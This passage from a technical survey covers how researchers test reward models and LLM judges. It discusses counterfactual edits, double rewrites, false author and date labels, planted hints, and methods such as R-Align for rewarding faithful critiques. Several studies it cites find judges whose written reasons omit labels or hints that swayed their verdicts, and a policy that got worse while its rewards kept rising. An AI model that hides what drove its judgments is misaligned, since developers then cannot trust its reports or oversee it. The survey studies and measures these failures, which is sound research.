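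In one example, a student asks for advice about a school exam. Making the preferred answer vaguer lowers its score, but it still beats the other answer. The researchers call this edit a semifactual because the outcome doesn't change. Making the preferred answer encourage cheating lowers its score enough that it loses, so they call that edit a counterfactual. Across many comparisons, the share of edits to a feature that reverse the outcome roughly measures how much that feature affects the reward model's preferences.

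The method revealed differences that the rankings alone did not show. Two reward models with the same architecture but different training data both preferred an answer refusing to give out private information about a phone number. One reversed its preference when edits made the refusal less appropriate, relevant or assertive. The other reversed only when the refusal became less sensitive or less informative. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second model had a more trustworthy basis for the same choice, since it responded mainly to the privacy risk. In another example, the second model scored a refusal to help with betting on dog fights higher after an edit made the refusal disrespectful. Two larger reward models also preferred some disrespectful rewrites.

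These reversal rates are hard to compare across features. Encouraging a student to cheat is a much bigger change than adding a few unnecessary words, so a reward model can look more sensitive to harm because the edit was more drastic. The gap between the original scores also matters, since a small change can reverse the ranking only when the scores are close. Sometimes none of the 15 edits reverses the ranking. In HelpSteer2, whose answers are long, the researchers found reversals from both directions in only a third of comparisons.

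### Edits that change more than one thing

The main objection to all these tests is that an edit rarely changes only one feature. Deleting the emergency call also makes the answer shorter and perhaps calmer. When Chen and colleagues asked a model to lengthen sentences without changing their claims, it added phrases such as "as is well known", which add new claims. If a rating changes after such an edit, the developer can't tell which change caused it.

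*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) proposes rewriting each answer twice. For example, a developer may want to know whether a reward model favors a warm tone. A language model rewrites a warm answer in a neutral tone, then rewrites the result in a warm tone again. The developer compares the reward model's scores for the two rewrites and ignores the original's score. If the language model corrects spelling whenever it rewrites, both rewrites will have correct spelling, so the corrections can't explain a difference between their scores.

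Let $R(y)$ now stand for the score of answer $y$, and let $\text{Re}(y, w)$ be a rewrite that adds the feature if $w=1$ and removes it if $w=0$. The estimated effect for one answer is

$$\delta = \begin{cases} R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\text{Re}(y,0)) & \text{if } y \text{ has the feature} \\ R(\text{Re}(y,1)) - R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)) & \text{if it doesn't} \end{cases}$$

Averaging $\delta$ over many answers gives the effect of the feature. The following scores are invented. The reward model adds 0.5 points for warmth, and spelling mistakes cost the first answer 2 points:

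| Answer | Original | Tone reversed | Tone restored | Estimate from one rewrite | Estimate from two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, with mistakes | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 3.0 − 4.5 = −1.5 | 5.0 − 4.5 = 0.5 |
| Neutral, no mistakes | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 − 4.0 = 0.5 | 4.5 − 4.0 = 0.5 |

Comparing the two original answers would suggest that warmth lowers the rating by one point. Rewriting once gives an average effect of −0.5, because correcting the spelling raised the neutral version's score. Rewriting twice gives the correct effect of 0.5.

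Reber and colleagues tested the method on whether a film review starts with a vowel, a feature that shouldn't matter. They added spelling mistakes only to reviews that started with one. One of these reviews originally scored −7.6. It scored −5.6 after a rewrite made it start with a consonant, and still −5.6 after a second rewrite restored the vowel. With a single rewrite, starting with a vowel would have appeared to lower the score by two points, but comparing the two rewrites gave an effect of zero. As the researchers added more mistakes, the estimates from single rewrites got worse, while those from double rewrites stayed close to zero.

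Reber and colleagues then applied the method to several leading reward models. They found much smaller effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than a simple comparison of answers with and without each feature. They suggest that much of what looks like a bias toward long answers may come from the comparison rather than the reward model. They don't show what would happen to a policy trained on the ratings, though, and a small preference for length could still add up over many rounds of training.

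Rewriting twice removes only the side effects that are the same in both directions. Suppose the language model always adds a sentence when making an answer warmer and deletes one when making an answer neutral. If the reward model gives 0.3 points for the extra sentence, the method will estimate a true effect of 0.5 as 0.8. The proof that the method works also assumes that side effects add the same amount to the score whether or not the feature is present. A reward model that penalized spelling mistakes more heavily in formal answers would violate this assumption.

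A side effect of changing a feature is sometimes arguably part of the feature. For example, a reassuring extra sentence may be what makes an answer warm. Reber and colleagues point out that asking for a "more helpful" answer and asking for a more helpful answer "providing additional relevant information" produce different rewrites, so they measure different things. The developer has to decide what a word like "helpful" means before measuring how much helpfulness affects the rating. Rubric writers have the same problem with vague criteria.

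A developer can also check whether a side effect of the edit, such as a change in length, could explain the result. In the study of overstated claims, edits that widened a claim usually made it longer, and edits that strengthened it usually made it shorter. Chen and colleagues therefore compared the two kinds of edit separately among sentences that got longer and sentences that got shorter. The gap between the two kinds was 0.149 among the longer sentences and 0.073 among the shorter ones, so length doesn't account for it. For factual content, a developer can avoid rewriting by assembling answers from separate claims, as Zhu did for science questions, and then leaving one out, but that wouldn't work for tone, which affects the whole answer.

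### Taking away the question

Researchers can also leave the answer alone and change the information the grader gets about the task. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models for mathematics this way by removing the problem, replacing it with a different one, or changing its numbers. It also tested cutting out part of the solution. Of these changes, removing the problem generally moved scores the least. The researchers conclude that these reward models mostly assess whether a solution is coherent, without checking that it solves the problem.

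In a further test, a small Llama model wrote eight solutions to each problem and an 8-billion-parameter reward model chose one. The table gives the average accuracy of the chosen solutions on four sets of problems:

| What the reward model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reward model, single solution | 24.8% |
| Problem and full solution | 35.2% |
| Solution without the problem | 32.2% |
| Problem and second half of the solution | 32.2% |
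| Problem and first half of the solution | 32.6% |
| Solution with a different problem | 24.0% |

These results support a weaker conclusion than the title suggests. Removing the problem eliminated 3 of the 10.4 points that the reward model had added, about as much as removing half of the solution did. When a stronger model wrote 16 solutions, the loss was only 0.4 points, but the reward model had added only 2.1.

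The reward model may also have recovered much of the problem from the solution. A solution that begins "Anna has 12 apples and gives away 5" contains most of what a reader needs to check it. When the problem was replaced with a different one, every solution was wrong, so the reward model had no sound basis for choosing among them. Its poor choices then suggest that it was using the problem when it had one. Xu, Dong and colleagues treat sensitivity to a mismatched problem as a preference for consistency, but a grader that checked solutions properly would also respond to the mismatch.

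A more direct test would compare two coherent solutions, one to the given problem and one to a slightly different problem. A reward model that scored solutions without using the problem would have no basis for scoring the first one higher.

### Training reward models on edited answers

Developers can use edits both to reveal that a reward model depends on the wrong features and to train a better one. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method called Crome. A language model first lists the features that ought to matter for a question, such as accuracy and relevance. It then makes an answer better or worse on one of these features, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

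Other training pairs teach the reward model what to ignore. The researchers take two answers, attach an unrelated question to both, and label the pair a tie. Neither answer is any use for the new question, so the fact that one is longer or better organized shouldn't earn it a higher score. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores and $\sigma$ is the Bradley–Terry formula for turning a difference into a probability, the penalty for a tied pair is

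$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\right]$$

The penalty is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by two points. One advantage is that nobody has to list the irrelevant features in advance. The researchers also tried paraphrasing answers and labeling the two versions a tie, but a paraphrase can accidentally change the content, which makes the tie label wrong.

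With Gemma-2-9B as the starting model, Crome reached 87.8% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training and 82.5% for the method in *RRM*, which also adds artificial pairs to the training data. Most of Crome's advantage came from questions about safety and reasoning. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced the edits, so the reward model may have learned partly from Gemini's knowledge instead of from the structure of the pairs. When the researchers used the weaker Gemma-3-27B to produce the edits, accuracy was 85.2%, which suggests that the structure helps, although Gemma-3-27B is still larger than the model they were training.

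Srivastava and colleagues also tested the reward models on 23 kinds of changes that preserve an answer's meaning, such as paraphrases and irrelevant comments. They hadn't trained Crome on these changes, so the test shows whether its robustness carries over to new ones. Crome was more accurate than the alternatives on 21 of the 23, but its accuracy was still 19.8% lower than on the unaltered answers. The drop for *RRM* was 21.5%, so much of Crome's lead on the altered answers came from being more accurate to begin with. One possible reason for Crome's drop is that a reward model can satisfy the tie labels by recognizing that an answer is off topic, and still favor length when the answer is on topic.

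Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use edits to decide how much each training pair should count. Simple rules change the formatting, wordiness or tone of the answer that people preferred, and the method measures how much its lead over the other answer changes. If the lead changes by $s$ points on average, the pair's weight in training is

$$w = \max(0.1,\ 1 - s)$$

For example, if the preferred answer leads by 1.2 points, but by only 0.8 after the rules remove its headings, $s$ is 0.4 and the pair counts for 0.6 of its usual weight. The full method adds a penalty to $s$ when an edit reverses the ranking. The edited answers are used only to set the weights, so the reward model doesn't learn from them directly.

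When the researchers calculated the weights once before training, the 4-billion-parameter reward model got 38.5% of the hardest pairs in RM-Bench right, compared with 41.3% for ordinary training. When they recalculated the weights throughout training, accuracy rose to 50.0%. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 49.8% to 54.4%. A reward model can do worse than chance on these pairs because their surface cues are misleading. The gain is substantial, but it only brought the smaller model to the 50% expected from random guessing. Liu and colleagues edited only the preferred answers, so the method can miss pairs in which the other answer's style affects the ranking.

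*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead tries to separate relevant from irrelevant features inside the reward model. Its method, CausalRM, doesn't need anyone to specify that, say, length is irrelevant, and the paper reports better results than two methods that do. This is useful when a developer doesn't know which irrelevant features the reward model has picked up. But CausalRM doesn't name the features it separates, so the developer would still have to edit answers to find out whether the relevant part matches any stated ground.

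## Whether the written explanation produced the verdict

A grader's critique can fit its verdict without showing what produced it, as the explanations of the imaginary word-counting grader did. If critiques reliably showed the cause, developers could read them, which takes a minute each, and skip most of the tests on edited answers, which take many extra runs.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its output. They imagine a system that explains its outputs by highlighting parts of its input. It highlights random nouns and verbs when the output is right, and random punctuation when the output is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because highlighted punctuation would warn them of errors, but the highlights never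 show how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people can't judge faithfulness by reading explanations, since they would have to know how the model works, and anyone who knew that wouldn't need an explanation.

They also expect no explanation to be completely faithful, because a short account of a complicated process has to leave something out. They would rather ask how faithful a model's explanations are, and for which tasks.

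People have the same problem. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people often explain their choices using common ideas about what makes a thing attractive, not by observing their own thinking. A language model has learned from many explanations of why one text is better than another, so it could probably write a convincing one for whichever answer it picked.

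### Checking critiques against verdicts

In a September 2026 study of judging methods, Zhang and colleagues measured how often judges' written critiques supported their verdicts. Two models, the small Qwen2.5-3B and the larger GPT-OSS-20B, judged medical and scientific answers against rubrics. A third model, GPT-OSS-120B, then checked each critique against its verdict. A critique supported "true" only if it backed every required part of the criterion, while identifying one missing part was enough to support "false". Critiques too vague to justify the verdict failed.

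The researchers varied the judging method in eight settings, each combining a judge, a subject and a policy. They tested the trained policies on two benchmarks per setting, which gives 16 comparisons:

| Change in method | Fit of critique and verdict | Accuracy of verdicts | Trained policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict before the critique instead of after | Better in 7 of 8 | Best of three methods in 5 of 8 | Better in 12 of 16 |
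| Scores from 0 to 10 instead of true or false | Worse in 7 of 8 | Better in 3 of 8 | Better in 10 of 16 |
| Whole rubric at once instead of one criterion at a time | Much worse with the small judge, mixed with the larger one | Worse in 7 of 8 | Better in 6 of 16 |

(The third method in the first row was to give a verdict without any critique.)

Critiques fitted the verdict best when the judge wrote them afterwards, too late to influence it. Good fit is therefore weak evidence that a critique produced the verdict. After writing "true", a judge only has to find support for it in the answer. If the judge writes the critique first, it may mention points on both sides, and a mixed critique doesn't clearly support either verdict.

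A mismatch between explanation and verdict is more informative than a match because it reveals a fault. If a judge writes that an answer never urges an emergency call and then marks the criterion "urges an emergency call" true, the verdict didn't follow from the critique, and at least one of them is wrong. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that when models decided legal cases, their choice of party occasionally seemed to contradict the reasoning they had just written.

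The reliability of an audit also depends on the auditor. *C2-Faith* (2026) tested language models as auditors by planting errors in written reasoning and deleting steps from it, and found that the ranking of the models depended on the task. In Zhang and colleagues' study, GPT-OSS-120B also graded the trained policies and was one of the three models whose votes determined which verdicts counted as correct. Its tendencies could therefore have affected every column of the table.

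The order of critique and verdict doesn't show whether the critique gives the judge's actual reasons. A judge could report its reasons accurately after giving a verdict, or settle on a verdict early and then write a critique to match. Wang and colleagues warn that written reasoning often justifies a biased decision instead of producing it, even when the reasoning comes first. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found that a judge that reasons first commits to a verdict in its reasoning and then copies it as the final verdict. This shows that the final verdict follows the text, but doesn't explain what led the judge to commit to it.

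### Better judgments and better policies

More accurate verdicts do not always train better policies. Scoring from 0 to 10 made one judge, GPT-OSS-20B, less accurate, but its scores still trained better policies in seven of eight comparisons, probably because they produced fewer ties.

The two formats are hard to compare on accuracy, though, because a true-or-false verdict is either right or wrong, while a score that is one point off still counts as 90% accurate. The same problem affects repeatability. Scores from 0 to 10 looked more repeatable than true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight settings, but a change from 6 to 5 counts only a tenth as much as a change from "true" to "false".

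Giving the verdict first also helped policies most when the judge was weak. With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, it gave the best result of the three methods in all eight comparisons, including one tie. In one setting, the policy scored 41.4% on ResearchQA when the verdict came first and 37.1% when the critique did. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, giving the verdict first produced the best result in only four of eight comparisons, again including one tie.

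Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge writes inaccurate critiques, which then lead it to wrong verdicts. If so, the critiques did influence the verdicts and made the policies worse, so making a verdict depend on written reasons helps only if the reasons are good.

But the researchers didn't test this explanation directly, and another comparison complicates it. A critique written after the verdict can't change it, so a judge that writes one should train policies about as well as a judge that writes none. Yet policies trained with the first judge did better in 12 of 16 comparisons. The request for a critique may change how the judge reaches its verdict, or some of these small differences may be noise.

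The advantage is also less clear for a larger policy. When the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model, giving the verdict first raised scores on three of four tests by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points. It lowered the score on the fourth by 3.5 points, so the average was slightly lower.

### False labels on unchanged answers

To test whether explanations leave out real influences, researchers need an influence they control. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached false labels to answers without changing the answers. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of simple explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a test of creative writing. After each pair in the prompt, they added labels, for example dating one answer to 2025 and the other to 1950. The judge picked the better answer and gave a brief reason. The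 researchers then swapped the labels and asked again.

The paper's methods section defines the "verdict shift rate" as the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped, but its tables give the difference between two selection rates. The figures below use the tables' definition.

An earlier paper, *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), gives the rates behind one of these differences. GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer 72% of the time when it was labeled "new" and 42% of the time when it was labeled "old", a shift of 30 percentage points. At least 30 of the 100 verdicts must therefore have changed, but the number could be higher. If 36 verdicts moved toward the newer label and 6 moved away from it, 42 would have changed, and the tables would still show a 30-point shift. Random changes mostly cancel out in the difference, whereas a count of changed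 verdicts would include them.

| Labels | Answers | Judge | Shift, in points | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New or old | ELI5 | GPT-4o | 30 | 0% |
| New or old | ELI5 | Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% |
| New or old | ELI5 | Gemma-3-27B | 37 | 46% |
| Expert or unknown author | ELI5 | GPT-4o | 18 | 0% |
| New or old | Stories | Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% |
| Educated or uneducated author | Stories | Qwen3-235B | 74 | 13% |
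| Black or white author | ELI5 | Qwen3-235B | −3 | 46% |

These judges are no longer new, since GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku came out in the first half of 2024, and Gemma 3 and Qwen3 in 2025. With only 100 pairs, a shift of a few points could be chance, while the shifts of 30 points or more are too large to be explained that way. GPT-4o's preference for "human" over "language model" labels on ELI5, at 6 points, is one of the small shifts.

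Across all labels and judges, the average shift was about 23 points on stories and 18 on ELI5, while the judges mentioned the label in their reasons 2% of the time on stories and 10% on ELI5. Marioriyad and colleagues suggest that judges rely more on hidden shortcuts when the standard of quality is open-ended. Gender labels had little effect on any judge, and no judge mentioned them.

The last row of the table shows that mentioning a label is also poor evidence of its influence. Qwen3-235B referred to the authors' ethnicity in almost half of its reasons, but swapping the labels made hardly any net difference to its choices. A developer who searched the explanations for bias would have suspected ethnic bias in Qwen3's verdicts and noticed nothing wrong with GPT-4o's.

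### What silence about a label shows

Marioriyad and colleagues assume that a faithful judge should ignore the labels or admit to using them. But some labels could be reasonable evidence. A judge that can't check a medical claim can reasonably trust an answer from 2025 more than one from 1950, since many treatments have changed. Expert authorship is also a reason to trust an answer. The prompt included instructions to consider correctness and clarity, but no instruction to ignore the labels and no warning that they were false.

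This defense is much weaker for stories, because a story's date is weak evidence of its quality. Claude 3 Haiku's shift of 71 points is therefore hard to justify. Even where a label is good evidence, a developer needs to know that the judge used it. If GPT-4o chooses an answer because of its date but writes only about clarity, the stated grounds are incomplete.

Qwen3's explanations may have been more faithful than its 32-point shift suggests. They mentioned the date 57% of the time, but the paper doesn't report whether these were the cases in which the date changed the verdict. If they were, the explanations correctly disclosed the date's influence, and the developer's complaint would be that Qwen3 used a questionable ground.

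Leaving the label out of an explanation doesn't prove that the judge hid anything, either. The prompt asked why the chosen answer was better, and a label doesn't make an answer better. The label could also have worked indirectly, by making the newer answer seem more accurate. "This answer is more accurate" would then be honest but incomplete, because it would omit the label's effect. The judge wrote its verdict before its reason, so the experiment doesn't test critiques written before the verdict.

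*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) develops this objection for models that reason before answering multiple-choice questions. Earlier researchers had added hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A" and counted the reasoning as unfaithful if the hint changed the answer and the reasoning didn't mention it. By this test, at least 80% of cases were unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the test wrongly counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful.

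To separate the two, they generated many explanations for each question and calculated how often at least one would mention the hint. With 16 explanations, the figure approached 90% for Gemma-3-4B, a small model, when the hint came from a professor. It stayed below 50% for two other models, and it barely rose for hints hidden in metadata or formatting.

The 90% figure is not very reassuring, because if each explanation had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 explanations would mention it 89% of the time. A developer who reads one critique per verdict would still usually miss the influence. Zaman and Srivastava claim only that omitting the hint doesn't prove an explanation unfaithful. Whether or not such explanations are faithful, swapping the labels reveals their influence more reliably than reading the critiques.

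### Removing or replacing the reasoning

A more direct test than giving a judge false labels is to change its written explanation and check whether the verdict changes to match. Researchers have mostly done this with the reasoning that models write before an answer, but the same tests could work on a critique written before a verdict.

In the simplest version, Zaman and Srivastava replaced the reasoning with three dots and asked for the answer again, using only cases in which the reasoning had not mentioned the hint. The answer changed in more than 20% of these cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model, so reasoning that left out the hint still sometimes affected the answer.

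If removing the critique doesn't change the verdict, the result is harder to interpret. Suppose a judge is checking whether an answer about chest pain advises emergency care, and the answer begins "Call an ambulance now". The judge will probably mark the criterion true with or without a critique. The critique wasn't necessary, then, but it may still have produced the verdict when it was there. Removing the critique is more useful for close calls, where the verdict might change without it.

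Other tests make smaller changes. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) cuts the reasoning off at different points or changes a number in its last sentence, then checks whether the final answer changes. A developer could test a rubric grader in a similar way by replacing "the answer urges an emergency call" with "the answer never urges an emergency call" and letting the grader continue to its verdict.

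Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, did something similar with 12 open reasoning models and 7,186 problems. One task, deciding whether to accept a research paper, is close to grading. The test had three steps:

1. The model solves the problem, and another model, o3, identifies the conclusion that each part of its output supports.
2. The researchers insert a plausible but flawed argument for a different conclusion at the start of the model's reasoning, and the model continues from there.
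3. They check whether the reasoning or the answer changed, and whether the parts of each output agree.

An output counted as faithful if the inserted argument had some effect and the outputs with and without it were both coherent. An output could change its position partway through and still be coherent, but only if it identified the error in its earlier reasoning. 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful, mostly because their parts supported different conclusions. There were more failures in mathematics and code than in legal decisions and paper reviews, which is mildly encouraging for graders of open-ended answers.

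The standard can penalize a model for correctly rejecting a bad argument. Suppose a model notices the flaw in the inserted argument, explains it and returns to its original conclusion. Neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed, so by the paper's formula the argument had no influence and the model counts as unfaithful. Yet a developer would want a grader to reject an inserted critique claiming that an answer never urges an emergency call when the answer plainly does.

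A better test for graders would plant both sound and flawed critiques and count how often the verdict follows each kind. A grader that accepts every planted critique is easy to mislead, and if it ignores them all, the critiques don't affect its verdicts. Han and colleagues also used arguments written by o3, and a model may treat another model's reasoning differently from its own.

They also found that accuracy was only weakly related to faithfulness once they accounted for differences between models and tasks, so a generative reward model with accurate verdicts could still write unfaithful critiques. In some model families, reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers seemed to reduce faithfulness without reducing accuracy. This matters for generative reward models because they usually learn from a similar reward.

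Asking the model afterward doesn't reliably show whether the written explanation produced the verdict. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) planted a reason for leaving an expected item out of a list, then asked the model why the item was missing. Another model classified each reply as disclosing the planted reason, inventing a different one or avoiding the question. The paper's main finding is that reasoning traces influence models' outputs but models don't disclose that influence.

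Researchers can also look for the cause of a verdict in the judge's internal activity. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found that the internal activity of four judges before their verdicts predicted whether those verdicts would change when the two answers swapped places. As the paper acknowledges, this doesn't show that the judges used that activity. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) altered internal activity during a run and measured how the verdict changed. This shows that the activity can affect a verdict, but not that the judge relied on it when nothing was altered, and the paper doesn't claim otherwise.

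### Making the judge collect its evidence first

A developer can try to design the judge so that its verdict must depend on its critique, instead of testing whether it did. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) proposes a three-stage method. The judge first writes notes on each criterion, quoting the text that supports them, and can't edit the notes afterward. It then scores each criterion using only the notes, and the scores determine the verdict.

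The researchers compared using locked notes with asking for a verdict directly. In most tests, five small open judges compared two paraphrases of the same summary, so neither deserved to win. The judges first saw false labels indicating whether a language model or an older program had written each summary, and then the true ones. After seeing the true labels, they changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases when asked for it directly, and in 5% to 22% with locked notes.

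Judges told to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, but without locked notes, still changed 76% to 82% of their verdicts. When the researchers padded one summary with repetition, these judges moved toward the longer summary more than judges that gave a direct verdict did. The published prompt for this method asks for the verdict before the explanation, which may be part of the reason.

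These results are promising but limited. Judges with locked notes called 82% to 94% of the unlabeled pairs ties, while judges giving a direct verdict almost never did. A tie is the right verdict for two paraphrases, but the main tests don't show whether the method also resists false labels when one summary is better. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals and ran each test only once.

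Their finding that explanations changed a great deal when labels were added, even if the verdict stayed the same, is hard to accept. They report an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, but two completely unrelated texts would score about 0.5 by their formula, so these figures probably measure something else.

The lock also depends on the judge following an instruction, because the published prompt tells it to use only its notes but still contains the summaries and their labels. A developer could enforce the rule by sending the notes to a second model that never sees the summaries. The verdict could then depend only on the notes and on that model's own biases and randomness.

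The first model could still choose evidence to suit a label or a confident tone. It might quote the emergency advice from an answer labeled "expert" and overlook the same advice in an answer labeled "unknown". The second model would follow the notes faithfully and still give the two answers different verdicts. To catch this, a developer has to swap the labels or edit the answers and check whether the notes change.

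## Training graders on reasons as well as verdicts

A developer can also try to improve critiques during training by rewarding the grader for its reasons as well as its verdict. Training usually rewards generative reward models only for the verdict, and when the choice is between two answers, a random guess is right half the time. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, contrast this with mathematics and coding, where a model seldom reaches a correct solution by chance.

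*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One answer offers sympathy and a few bulleted suggestions. The other explains the role of the amygdala and tells the user to practice more. A grader picks the first answer because a bulleted list is easier to scan. Its verdict is right, but it overlooks the sympathy. If the grader writes eight critiques of this pair in training and picks the first answer in six, GRPO gives each of those six an advantage of 0.58, whether it mentions the sympathy or only the bullets.

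Training on verdicts alone can make a grader's reasons worse. When Wang and colleagues trained a grader this way, the share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%, and more of its reasons concerned only style. The researchers suggest that a grader gains nothing from checking for specific faults if an easier cue leads to the same verdict.

### Scoring reasons against people's

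The study by Wang and colleagues came from Alibaba's Qwen team and two Chinese universities in February 2026. They measured how many of people's reasons a grader finds:

1. They took 1,000 pairs of answers from HelpSteer3, a collection in which human experts explain their preferences.
2. GPT-5 split the explanations into single reasons, dropping vague remarks and merging duplicates. The researchers kept pairs with three to seven reasons, and the average was 4.4.
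3. The grader lists its own reasons, most important first, and then gives a verdict. Every grader lists the same number of reasons, such as five.
4. Another language model scores from 0 to 1 how well the grader's reasons match each human one. Calling an answer illogical without identifying the illogical part scores 0.
5. Each of the grader's reasons can match only one human reason, so one broad complaint can't earn credit for several.

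For pair $k$, let $n_k$ be the number of human reasons and $S_k$ the highest total score that one-to-one matching allows. Over $N$ pairs, rationale consistency is

$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{n_k}$$

On the advertisements for Tips, o3 gave three of the experts' four reasons, missing only the first response's use of hashtags, and scored 0.75. o3-mini reached the same verdict but scored 0.

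Even the experts' list of reasons is open to dispute. One was that the first response broke the limit, but the user wrote only "count limit 100". The response's four advertisements total about 65 words, so it broke the limit only if the user meant characters.

The best of 19 models scored about 0.4. o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3, although their verdicts were about equally accurate, and Gemini 3 Flash scored well below Gemini 3 Pro. These models all predate February 2026, so newer ones may do better. Using a different model to match the reasons hardly changed the scores. The ranking of models was also similar on 207 pairs of creative writing with different annotators, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

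A score of 0.4 is hard to judge without a human score to compare it with. The lists combine comments from several annotators, so a careful person working alone would probably miss some of the reasons too. The limit on the number of reasons also caps the score, because a grader that lists five can recover at most 71% of a list of seven.

Wang and colleagues call correct verdicts with incorrect reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, this term usually refers to a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue different goals later. A grader that picks the right advertisement because of its emoji has only learned a shortcut, which requires no hidden goal or attempt to deceive.

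### Turning the score into a reward

To train a grader, Wang and colleagues multiply a score for its reasons by a score for its verdict. The score for reasons is average precision, a measure from research on search engines that gives more credit for matches near the top of a list. Let $n$ be the number of human reasons, and let $h_k$ be 1 if the grader's $k$-th reason matches one of them and 0 if not. Let $P_k$ be the share of the grader's first $k$ reasons that match, and let $v$ be 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The reward is

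$$R = v \times \frac{1}{n}\sum_k P_k h_k$$

Suppose the experts gave four reasons, and the grader's first and third reasons match two of them. $P_1$ is 1 and $P_3$ is 2/3, so the reward is $(1 + 2/3)/4$, or 0.42. If the same two matches came fourth and fifth, the reward would be $(1/4 + 2/5)/4$, or 0.16. In either case, a wrong verdict would reduce the reward to zero.

This formula doesn't penalize wrong reasons listed after the last match, and the limit on the number of reasons doesn't apply in training. A grader can therefore add guesses to the end of its list without lowering its reward.

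With this reward, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen grader got 87.1% on RM-Bench and 82.0% on JudgeBench, a test of difficult judgments about knowledge and reasoning. The same model trained on verdicts alone got 84.9% and 75.7%. Rationale consistency also improved, though much less in creative writing, which the training data didn't cover:

| Training | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 24% |
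| Verdicts only | 21% | 17% |
| Verdicts and reasons | 37% | 25% |

In creative writing, rewarding the reasons did little more than prevent the decline that came with training on verdicts. Some of the larger gain on HelpSteer3 may therefore come from learning the kinds of faults its annotators tend to mention.

The policy trained with the new grader also did better at creative writing, scoring 69.1% on the newer version of Arena-Hard, compared with 62.0% for a policy trained with the verdict-only grader. On hard prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

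### Penalizing correct verdicts with faulty reasons

Lai and colleagues began with two graders that were almost equally accurate. On HelpSteer3, Qwen3-14B got 74.1% of verdicts right and RRM-32B got 74.7%. Yet a policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B eventually got much worse, even though its rewards kept rising.

The graders' reasons differed more than their verdicts. For each pair, the researchers had a reference explanation of the correct verdict. A checking model identified the decisive factors in the reference and then decided whether the grader's critique explicitly named them. The researchers call the share of correct verdicts that fail this check spurious correctness. It was 40.0% for Qwen3-14B and 59.0% for RRM-32B. They also report a fidelity score, the share of all verdicts that are correct and pass the check:

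$$\text{fidelity} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{spurious correctness})$$

R-Align, their training method, gives a reward of 1 if the verdict is correct and the critique passes, and 0 otherwise. The results for Qwen3-14B on HelpSteer3 were:

| Training | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| Verdicts only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 40.1% |
| R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 54.0% |

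Training on verdicts didn't always make the reasons worse. For an 8-billion-parameter grader, it lowered spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 from 45.8% to 44.6%, while R-Align lowered it to 34.6%.

The researchers then trained policies with these graders and averaged each policy's scores on eight benchmarks. With the larger grader, the average rose from 53.9 before training to 61.7 with R-Align and 59.4 with verdict-only training. With the smaller grader, the averages were 59.7 and 57.6, although the R-Align policy's score on one instruction-following test fell from 32.0 to 26.9.

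Across the graders tested, fidelity on HelpSteer3 correlated at 0.947 with the average score of the resulting policy, compared with 0.366 for accuracy. These figures come from a small set of related graders, so if RRM-32B's collapsed policy was an outlier, it could account for much of the difference between the two correlations.

R-Align's main weakness is that it trains graders on reference explanations that another model often wrote to fit a verdict it already had. For HelpSteer3, Gemini 3 Pro merged the comments of human annotators. For most of the other data, it received the correct label and had to explain why the preferred answer was better. If the answers did not differ in any important way, it was told to justify the label by minor factors such as tone or brevity.

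Gemini 3 Pro also checked the critiques in the tests, including its own, which had the lowest rates of spurious correctness, from 1.6% to 5.6%. People rechecked 53 critiques and mostly agreed with Gemini. Their agreement suggests that Gemini can compare two explanations well, but not that the reference explanations are right.

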